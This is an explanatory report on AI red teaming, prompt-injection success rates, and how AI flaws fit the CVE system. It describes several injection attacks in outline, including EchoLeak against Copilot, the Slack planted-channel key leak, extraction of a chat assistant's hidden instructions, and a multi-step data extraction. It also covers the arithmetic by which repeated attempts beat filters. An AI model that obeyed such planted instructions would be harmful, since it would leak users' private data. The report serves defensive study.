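
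In total, these attacks broke 42 of 44 defences at least in part. That rate can't be generalised to all defences, because the researchers mostly chose which ones to attack. Athalye and colleagues came closest to a fair sample, since they examined every defence at the conference that was said to resist a white-box attacker but had no formal proof. The repeated, unexpected failures are still informative, because reviewers at leading conferences had accepted most of the image defences and their developers had usually tested them in good faith.

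Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in some tests let the attacker see how confident a filter was. They tested whether a defence could be broken at all and did not measure how much effort that would take. A criminal with a limited budget might give up much earlier. However, people did better than the programs. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the best automated search succeeded in 69%. Against image classifiers, by contrast, a program could outdo any human attacker. Nasr and colleagues therefore think that testing language models has more in common with computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular target.

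### What one percent means

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker against Anthropic's browser agent, and describes it as a meaningful risk. Suppose that a defence stops 99% of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For 500 attempts it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

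Attempts on real systems are usually correlated because some targets are harder than others, as the Opus 4.6 results suggested, and an attacker often tries variations of the same idea. If each attempt has no chance of success against half of all targets and a 2% chance against the other half, the average is still 1%. But the probability that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds is ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%. An attacker who can identify the weaker targets has an 87% chance of succeeding against one of them within 100 attempts.

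The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the testing company Gray Swan. A very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The lower rate at a hundred attempts is good for users, but 63% is still a poor result for a system that guards anything valuable.

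Correlation can also help the attacker. Many customers run copies of the same model, so an email that hijacks one person's assistant may well hijack thousands. The attacker can practise on their own copy, where the victim's supplier may not see the failed attempts, and send only the version that works.

A limit on attempts helps if the supplier can enforce it. At ten independent attempts, the 1% attacker's chance falls to 9.6%. Detection has a similar effect. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker permanently blocked. The chance of success before being blocked is

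*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p*) and each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a block (*d*), an attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being blocked, however patient they are. If half of all failures lead to a block, the chance is 2%. But with *d* at 10%, an attacker who can open ten new accounts has a 62% chance of succeeding with at least one of them. Facebook's checks for fake and stolen accounts address this problem, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

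### Current figures

Models have become much harder to hijack. In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. According to Antares in *Actual Status of AI Agents' Safety*, attackers compromised nearly every agent within 10 to 100 attempts.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did very well on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection that Gray Swan helped develop. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tools and graphical interfaces. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had little room left to improve. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from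 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. It also reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios.

Later models have continued to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, calls it the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. Its injection tests included a safeguard that can pass a suspicious request to Opus 4.8, so the results reflect the safeguard as well as the model. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, which shows that resistance to injection and resistance to misuse are separate properties.

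The type of attacker matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks. TechFeed reported 0.5% for one attempt on the same model in the benchmark. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a fourteenfold gap is large enough that a buyer relying on one figure could choose the wrong product. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found a similar contrast for jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from a program that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, and it usually needed only one or two rewrites.

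| Model | Attacker | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Very strong injection attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | Injection benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Adaptive injection tool | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Opus 5 | Injection benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the scenarios were chosen at random, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, by the same arithmetic as for the 6,000 emails to Irarrázaval's agent.

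Developers publish most of these numbers about their own products. Outside tests have found worse results, though they usually cover older models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public contest whose organisers included Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government testing bodies. Attackers had to hijack an agent and hide the hijacking from the user. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, counts 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, each of which failed at least once.

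*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) collected 194,331 attacks through an online game and used attacks from the game to compare 34 models. Models that reasoned before answering were more secure, but larger models were not. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when the attacker typed into the chat and higher ones when the attack arrived through a tool. Attacks typed into the chat are easier to test, but a stranger who wants to hijack someone else's agent will usually have to attack through a tool.

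### Security's own imperfect filters

Machine learning researchers can fairly reply that security practitioners also rely on filters that sometimes fail. Spam filters, antivirus programs and intrusion detectors all miss attacks, and companies install them without asking for a proof. Even encryption's security is probabilistic, since an attacker might guess the key.

The numbers are very different, however. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. Someone who had made a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 billion of finding it. Guessing more cleverly doesn't help unless the attacker finds a flaw in the cipher or steals the key. If 1% of attacks on a language model succeed, a few hundred attempts may be enough, and the attacker can learn from each failure.

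Spam filters are a closer comparison. Like the filters for language models, they are useful despite their errors. According to VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.8, safeguards cut successful attacks on coding tasks by about 70%. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web were crude. A company should keep a cheap defence even if an expert could beat it.

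The risk also depends on how much harm each missed message causes. A message that gets past a spam filter is usually an advertisement, which the recipient deletes, but one that gets past an agent's filter may lead the agent to send out the salary file before anyone has read the email. A bank can tolerate a fraud detector that misses 1% of fraudulent payments because it also caps transfers and can reverse some of them. A developer who has only the detector needs a much lower error rate, and that rate has to hold against attackers who will see the defence before they choose their attack.

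## Why does red teaming mean different things in the two fields?

Both fields took the term "red teaming" from the armed forces, and both use it to mean testing defences by asking people to attack them. In information security, a red team usually tries to reach a goal inside an organisation, such as obtaining a file that outsiders should not have. A red team for a language model usually tries to make the model produce something harmful.

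### War games and tiger teams

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces red teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. The Catholic Church, for example, appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against proposed saints. By the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for the players who took the Soviet side in simulations, while a blue team played the United States.

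In the 1970s, people who attacked computers at the owner's request often worked in "tiger teams", a name engineers had earlier given to specialists who looked for faults in spacecraft. One Air Force team worked from March 1972 to June 1973 on Multics, a time-sharing system that Saltzer and Schroeder had helped to develop. Karger and Schell reported serious vulnerabilities in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), although Multics was more secure than other systems of its day. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they thought the individual flaws mattered much less than their demonstration that malicious software could subvert the protection mechanism itself. They meant trap doors and Trojan horses, which are programs that secretly do something besides their apparent job. The intruder's software might remain in the system even after the owner repaired the original flaw.

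The attacks led to repairs. According to Multicians, a website about the system's history, one break-in exploited a bug in how Multics handled the details a program passes when it requests a service. Schroeder and Saltzer proposed that the hardware check these details automatically, and the manufacturer, Honeywell, built this into its later machines. MIT also kept a list of every verified hole that remained unfixed on its machine. Saltzer (1974) sent one version, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, to colleagues, including Schell.

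Anderson's panel had warned that failed break-ins prove little, but few organisations could wait for a security kernel. Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues described penetration testing in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* as a cost-effective measure until such designs were ready. They broke into this large time-sharing system and explained how to organise a team to do the same.

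The military term and the technical practice came together in the 1990s. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, a red team from the US National Security Agency broke into Defense Department networks with publicly available tools. By then companies were also selling penetration tests, in which testers typically have a week or two to find as many holes as they can in a defined target, such as a web shop. A red team exercise covers less, because the team imitates a particular kind of attacker and needs only one route to its goal. The exercise also tests whether the defenders notice the attack.

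### A security exercise, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether an outsider could steal its salary spreadsheet. An exercise might go like this:

1. *Objective.* The managers and the red team agree on the goal, which is to copy the file without anyone noticing.
2. *Rules of engagement.* The company authorises the attack in writing and sets limits. The team may send phishing emails to staff, for instance, but may not touch the servers that run the factory. Both sides name someone to call if anything breaks. Most of the security staff know nothing about the exercise.
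3. *A way in.* The team studies the company from outside and picks whatever looks easiest, perhaps an unpatched server, a reused password or an unlocked side door.
4. *From the way in to the goal.* The first account the team takes over probably cannot open the spreadsheet. The team looks for stored passwords and excessive permissions that lead to one that can.
5. *Detection.* The company's defenders, the blue team, do their normal work. The red team records the time of each action so that the two sides can later compare notes.
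6. *Report and repair.* The report explains each step of the route and recommends fixes. After the company has made them, the team may try again.

If a blue team analyst dismisses an alert about the intrusion on the second day and the red team gets the file on the ninth, the company has learned of a mistake that a scan of its servers would not have found, but it has learned little about the routes the team did not need to try. The company may also have picked the wrong objective, since a real criminal might prefer to encrypt the payroll system and demand a ransom.

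### From networks to chatbots

The first AI red teams worked much like other security teams. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report that Microsoft set one up in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks on classifiers. Hyrum Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, concluded from one of the team's engagements that access control and permissions were still the most important protection for systems that use machine learning, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's earlier work.

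Users can make a chatbot produce offensive messages without breaking into a server. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into posting racist and sexual messages. In 2022, two papers from AI companies described looking for such failures before release and called this red teaming.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the search at DeepMind. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. The researchers gave the first model the beginning of a list, "List of questions to ask someone: 1.", and let it continue. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. Only 2.3% of these questions were offensive themselves, compared with 36% in a set written by paid human attackers, so the automated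 test was better suited to finding bad answers to innocent questions.

Perez and colleagues then rewarded the question-writing model for provoking offensive replies. In one version the success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The model had found one weakness and kept exploiting it, which shows that a high success rate can come from a narrow search. The results also left out any harmful reply that the classifier failed to recognise.

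In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 American crowdworkers and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation. After each message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The project collected 38,961 attacks, and the workers rated about 35% of them successful. The models came in three sizes, and each size was tested in a plain version and with three safety measures. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they got larger. The workers' choices between replies also provided training data for making models safer, so the exercise had a kind of repair stage.

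The numbers are less reliable than they look, because people disagreed about what counted as a success. When three reviewers rated a sample of the attacks, their agreement with each other and with the attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure. Success in the payroll exercise is clearer, because it depends only on whether the team has the file.

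The attackers weren't typical of any particular group either. About 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, so they earned more by working fast, and some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another. Nobody tried to get malicious code, even though the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was a successful attack, but this method was missing from the collected data.

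The practice reached a much wider public in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, where the AI Village invited visitors to attack models from several leading companies. The organisers later reported that 2,244 people had held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and earned points for completing challenges chosen from a list. One got a model to agree that 9 + 10 = 21, and others tried to extract a credit card number that a model had instructions to hide. Feffer and colleagues found that time limits of this kind pushed testers towards quick attacks, so harder ones could go untested.

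In all three projects, the testers could reach the model only through text and succeeded when it produced a particular kind of text. They did not have to get past a blue team or find an unpatched server. Testing only through text made sense for a 2022 chatbot, which had no tools and could do harm mainly through what it wrote. The projects also suited machine learning researchers' habits, because they produced thousands of scored attempts to compare across models.

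### A loose definition in public policy

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned red teaming eight times, defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then companies and governments widely treated red teaming as a standard part of AI safety.

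Feffer and colleagues thought the definition far too vague to base rules on, because it did not specify who should do the testing, what they should look for or what should happen to the results. They examined six exercises, including DEF CON's and those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Expert testers sometimes had six or seven months, while crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published from only three of the exercises. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

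Feffer and colleagues relied on public reports, and companies may do more in private. Releasing a model after red teaming is also not a sign of failure if the developer has fixed the worst problems, but the published accounts often gave too little detail to tell whether it had. Feffer and colleagues credit all six exercises with finding harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had apparently missed.

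Their more debatable complaint, based on a survey of 104 research papers, was that "dissentive" risks received too much attention. These are risks where people disagree about what is harmful, such as hate speech or instructions for a bomb. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, while 19 dealt only with "consentive" risks, such as leaks of private data, which they considered unacceptable in any context. They also argued that attempts to reduce dissentive risks had made some models refuse harmless requests. But people can disagree about where hate speech begins and still agree that a chatbot should not abuse its users.

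In November 2024, *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defined the practice as the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. It described this evaluation as one part of the testing that software engineers have done for more than four decades. Officials wanted AI evaluators to avoid "reinventing the wheel", Baksh (2024) reported in *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*. Taken literally, CISA's definition would exclude Microsoft's team, because Microsoft is not a third party to its own products.

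### What each kind of test misses

That team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe two cases that show why neither kind of test can replace the other.

In one machine learning red-teaming exercise, testers posed as users in distress, including a bereaved person and someone who said they intended to self-harm, and looked for replies that might make things worse. A network red team would have found nothing wrong, because the user is not an attacker and a reply can do harm without anyone stealing data or exceeding their permissions. The testers needed psychologists, sociologists and doctors to help judge the replies.

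The other case concerned an application that processed videos with generative AI and used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders could not reach. Testers could have prompted the model for months without finding this flaw, and even a model that passed every jailbreak test would not have prevented the attack. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

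Some attacks combine the two. In one operation, Microsoft's team used prompts in a language with little training data to find out which internal functions an application could call. The team then planted instructions that made the model write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A team testing only prompts might have recorded the first step as a minor leak.

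Microsoft's definition of red teaming is broad enough to cover all of this. The "actor" in its threat models may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it unintentionally, yet most AI safety research assumes an attacker. They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarks, which can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. They chose the cases they present as evidence and don't count what the team found or missed, so the cases show what such a team can find but not how reliably.

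Published research is more divided. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams. Sinha and most of the others work at Carnegie Mellon University, several at its Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre funded by the US government. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, while none of the security papers did. None of the AI papers reported agreeing rules beforehand, scanning for ways in or exploiting ordinary software.

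Some of that contrast probably arises because reviewers are likely to put a paper that attacks a model in the AI group. Practitioners also do work they never publish, and Microsoft's team already worked in both fields. But the tools show the same pattern as the papers. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, catalogued 23 tools, of which 18 could run tests directly against a model and the other five helped testers with tasks such as writing prompts.

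Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a speciality within security red teaming. AI testers would gain rules of engagement and practice in imitating realistic attackers, while security teams would gain people who understand models. They also report the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different and that security's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. They reply that attackers will take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in the model or in the software around it.

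This answer fits the thief who wants the salary file, but not the user in distress, who isn't attacking anything. Sinha and colleagues partly allow for this by advising security teams to consult psychologists about harm to users and virologists about weapons. They also advise protecting testers from the disturbing material they may have to read, which isn't usually a concern when testing a payroll server.

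Other critics would widen red teaming beyond the model and the specialists who test it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but has become a search for flaws in models, which neglects the people and institutions around a system. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* summarises a report that calls for more public involvement. Members of the public may notice harms that specialists overlook, but somebody has to judge what they find. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* describes a public event at which judges worked all weekend to assess each submission by hand.

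### Practice in 2026

The two meanings still differ. SEI's *STPA-SEC for AI* (slides, March 2026) defines red teaming as a structured approach in which a group takes an adversary's perspective to find how a system could be attacked. Microsoft's conversations with distressed users would not fit that definition. The slides also repeat two criticisms of red teaming for generative AI, that it focuses on the model instead of the system and that it has too little connection to real-world harm.

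AI companies' published tests now include more attacks on agents. Anthropic's system cards from September 2026 report resistance to prompt injection as well as to malicious requests. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues described resembled a security exercise more than DEF CON's did, because attackers had to keep the hijacking hidden. Detection therefore mattered again, although a user reading an assistant's reply is a much weaker defender than a trained blue team.

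Models remain harder to repair than conventional software. Microsoft could remove the flaw in its video application by replacing one component. When a tester finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer, the developer can train the model to refuse it, but often doesn't know why the prompt worked or which other wordings would also work. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. Sinha and colleagues compare such weaknesses to Spectre, a processor flaw that manufacturers cannot fully patch and must contain with several partial defences. They suggest that a red team report the general weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it.

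## Why do weaknesses in AI models fit badly into the CVE system?

Security practitioners list classes of weakness in conventional software in one public catalogue and individual vulnerabilities in another, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Sinha and colleagues suggest sorting weaknesses in AI in much the same way. A weakness in a language model often looks like a class without clear members, because nobody can say exactly where it is, which versions have it or how to remove it.

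### A common name for each flaw

In the 1990s, makers of security tools each used their own names for flaws. A company with two scanners might get two warnings and have to work out whether they described one flaw or two. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, proposed a common list in January 1999, and MITRE launched it as CVE later that year. Each known vulnerability got a number, so that people and programs could refer to it in the same way. About 1,500 vulnerabilities received identifiers in the first year, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020).

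By April 2026 the CVE list had 327,000 records, and 502 organisations, called CVE numbering authorities, could issue identifiers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many of these authorities are software companies that number the flaws in their own products.

One record concerns GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss their work. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces it in full. The record came about as follows:

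1. *Report.* A researcher who goes by joaxcar found that prompt injection could expose the contents of a private issue, which is a discussion thread about a bug or task. The researcher reported this through GitLab's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.
2. *Identifier.* GitLab, a numbering authority, reserved the number CVE-2024-3303 in April 2024.
3. *Patch.* GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.
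4. *Weakness class.* GitLab filed the flaw under CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of the ways in which software goes wrong. A security company had proposed the class only in June 2024, after GitLab reserved the number.
5. *Severity.* GitLab scored the flaw 6.4 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
6. *Publication.* In February 2025, ten months after reserving the number, GitLab published the record, which lists the affected versions and tells customers to upgrade.

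CVSS version 3.1 turns eight choices into a score. Three of them describe the impact. GitLab chose "high" for confidentiality and integrity, which counts as 0.56 each, and "none" for availability. The impact part of the score is

6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.18

Four more choices describe how easy the attack is. The attacker works over a network (0.85), the attack is complex (0.44), the attacker needs an ordinary account (0.62) and a user has to take part (0.62):

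8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 1.18

The last choice is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. GitLab chose "no", so the two parts add up to 6.36, which rounds up to 6.4. This score depends heavily on judgement. The record describes only an attacker reading a private issue and does not explain why GitLab also rated integrity as high. With "none" for integrity, the score would have been 4.8. The formula also has no input for an attack's success rate, and the closest it has is the choice between low and high complexity.

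A CVE record works because the product has a name, some versions have the flaw and others don't, the flaw is distinct enough to get its own identifier, and somebody can fix it. Companies' scanners rely on these facts. Spring and colleagues give the example of a scanner that identifies a web server as Apache 2.2.31, looks up that version and reports CVE-2017-9788. US government rules also require civilian agencies to patch known vulnerabilities, and in practice "known" means listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. A dangerous flaw without an identifier can therefore get little attention.

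### A warning about nearly every neural network

In March 2020 CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, tried to describe adversarial examples as a vulnerability. Its public note covers neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence such a network's inputs can, with enough effort, make it give any wrong answer the attacker chooses. In the cases it knew of, this took between seconds and weeks of computing time on ordinary hardware. In one case, researchers made Tesla's autopilot change lanes by putting stickers on a closed road.

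The note is laid out like an ordinary advisory but lacks much of the usual content. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out, and several layers of defence around the model. It notified no suppliers because the note was not about any particular product, and it left the severity fields blank, so the score appears as 0.

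Gradient descent may not be the right thing to blame. Spammers fooled early filters that had learned simple scores for words, so the weakness seems broader than the training method that CERT/CC named. Nobody had a replacement for gradient descent that would remove adversarial examples the way a patch can remove a faulty line of code.

### Six stages with nothing to patch

CERT/CC gave the note an internal number but no CVE identifier. Spring, two of the note's other writers and April Galyardt then examined what would happen at each of six stages of vulnerability management if flaws like this one did get CVE identifiers.

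| Stage | Usual practice | With an identifier for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers and suppliers look for flaws | The writers of more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples would suddenly count as vulnerability researchers |
| Report intake | Analysts sort the reports and score their severity | The score comes out at 10.0, the maximum |
| Analysis | Engineers find the cause and a countermeasure | Both are open research questions, and few companies list the algorithms in their products |
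| Coordination | The finder and the supplier share information privately | Nobody owns the algorithm, and the flaw has been public for years |
| Disclosure | The supplier gets time to prepare a fix | Machine learning researchers publish without warning anyone |
| Response | Staff scan for affected versions and patch them | Scanners can't detect the flaw, and there is no patch |

The score is 10.0 because scorers are told to assume the reasonable worst case. An attacker might be able to act remotely and automatically, without an account or help from a user. The algorithm might be steering a car, where a crash would count as a loss of both integrity and availability, but it might also be sorting holiday photographs. Spring and colleagues suspected that the fault lay with CVSS, which people had already criticised for handling medical devices and robots badly.

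Spring and colleagues also checked the rules that numbering authorities had to follow in 2020. MITRE did not define vulnerabilities strictly. An issue counted as a vulnerability if the product's supplier considered it one. Otherwise, an authority had to ask whether the issue violated the product's security policy, and they suggested that a maximum error rate could serve as a policy for a classifier. The rules also allowed a single identifier for a whole specification if there was no secure way to use it. CVE-2004-2761, for MD5, an algorithm that produces short fingerprints of files, was a precedent. They concluded that the note deserved an identifier under the rules as written.

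Several people at CERT/CC disagreed and thought the problem belonged among the classes in CWE. No supplier was responsible for gradient descent, and many models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require staff to fix every numbered vulnerability by a deadline, and nobody could fix this one. Spring and colleagues could not decide whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions ought to change.

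Numbering individual trained models would solve some of these problems. Spring and colleagues imagined an identifier, nicknamed "CVE-tee", for the weakness exploited by a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two programs for detecting people in pictures. A trained model is a file with a version, and advice about it can be specific. A guarded site could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, which a printed pattern is much less likely to fool. However, an attacker who knew a model's defences could fool any trained model of the time, so each new release would have arrived with an open CVE. Researchers who saw an identifier as a black mark might also have stopped sharing their models.

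Part of the trouble was that the two fields used the term "threat model" differently. Spring and colleagues note that in machine learning papers it means a statement of what the attacker may do, while people who run security operations more often use it for findings about what attackers have done or can do. Spring and colleagues hoped that a shared system of identifiers would at least get the two groups talking.

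### Does the flaw belong to the model or the application?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to models. It proposes two tests: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA says the answer to both is almost always no. Someone with unrestricted access can fool most models, copy them or make them reveal training data, so repeating this in a CVE record for each model would add noise.

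NVIDIA compares weaknesses in AI models to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a search box. The database runs the commands as it should. The fault is in the application that passed them on, so the application gets the CVE. By the same reasoning, an application that lets strangers send unlimited queries to a model should get the CVE, and so should a framework (the software that loads and runs models) that executes malicious code hidden in a model file. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that an attacker has backdoored by poisoning its training data. This may justify a CVE because the model is a particular file that users can identify and replace.

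NVIDIA has an interest in the answer because it releases its own models. Its policy would keep most CVE records from being filed against those models and leave the work to application developers. But NVIDIA also makes frameworks, which would still get CVEs under the policy, so its argument isn't purely self-serving.

The comparison with SQL injection is limited because prompt injection is harder to fix. An application developer can reliably fix SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but has no equally reliable way to keep instructions and data apart in a prompt. NVIDIA's policy therefore often assigns responsibility for prompt injection to someone who can only limit the damage.

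In some cases, the model clearly matters. Apple received CVE-2019-8760 for a flaw in Face ID, which unlocks a phone when it recognises its owner. Face ID was a named Apple product, and Apple fixed the flaw by improving its machine learning models. A record from November 2026, in a later version of the list from CIRCL, covers an attack on Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding assistant. The attack could run commands in a customer's development environment, and the record links it to agents running "specific models", including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The identifier belongs to Amazon's product, as NVIDIA would want, but a customer would still have needed to know which model was running.

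Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* argues the opposite, that AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack identifiers. Zafran is a security company, so it has an interest too. Its argument is plausible because much routine scanning and patching depends on identifiers, but an identifier can't speed up a fix that nobody knows how to make.

NVIDIA's second test seems more useful than its first. If one version of a model has a weakness that another lacks, as with Face ID, a CVE number helps customers choose between them. If every model has the weakness, an entry in CWE describes it better. The decision is harder when a new model resists an attack more often than the old one but not always, as with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, because a CVE record has no standard way to express that one version is less vulnerable than another.

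### Prompt injections with and without numbers

Some prompt injections fit the CVE system well enough. The best known is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, published it in June 2025. The attacker sent an email with instructions written as if for its human recipient, which helped it get past Microsoft's injection filter. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions. Private data then leaked through the address of an image, much as in the later attack on Superhuman.

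Microsoft numbered the flaw CVE-2025-32711, scored it 9.3 and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had no patch to install. A year earlier, Microsoft had announced that it would number critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to do anything. Such an identifier doesn't help vulnerability scanners, but it gives the public a record of the flaw. In its record for Kiro Web, Amazon likewise tells customers that no action is required, and it gives the affected versions as a range of dates.

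PromptArmor had described a similar attack on Slack, the workplace chat service, in August 2024. An attacker with an account in the same workspace planted instructions in a public channel. When another user asked Slack's AI assistant for a key stored in a private conversation, the assistant could present a link that would send the key to the attacker if the user clicked it. Slack at first replied that letting members search public channels was intended behaviour, and later said it had deployed a patch. The flaw does not appear to have received a CVE identifier.

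The attacks on Copilot and Slack both used planted text to get private data out of a workplace assistant, but only the Slack attack required a click and an account. Suppliers' attitudes also matter, because numbering authorities have so much discretion. Outsiders can sometimes assign the number instead. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck assigned a CVE number to a flaw in OpsTree REMS that lets a logged-in user get the chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck rated the flaw as medium and listed no version that fixes it. Tenable, another security company, assigned a number to a flaw in the coding tool Windsurf, which could follow instructions placed in a file's name.

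By early December 2026, 32 CVE records referred to CWE-1427. This is not a count of all prompt injections with CVE numbers. MITRE's guidance warns that the class may be wrong for jailbreaks, or for prompts built from outside sources that a product should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection. At least one of the 32 records looks misfiled, since it describes a conventional flaw in an IBM operating system and doesn't mention a language model.

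Maugeri (2025) made a broader count in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, using a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. Some agents proposed a category for each record and others criticised the choice. About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. About two-thirds of these (1.05% of all records) were traditional vulnerabilities. This fits NVIDIA's view that most of what CVE can record about AI products is ordinary software problems.

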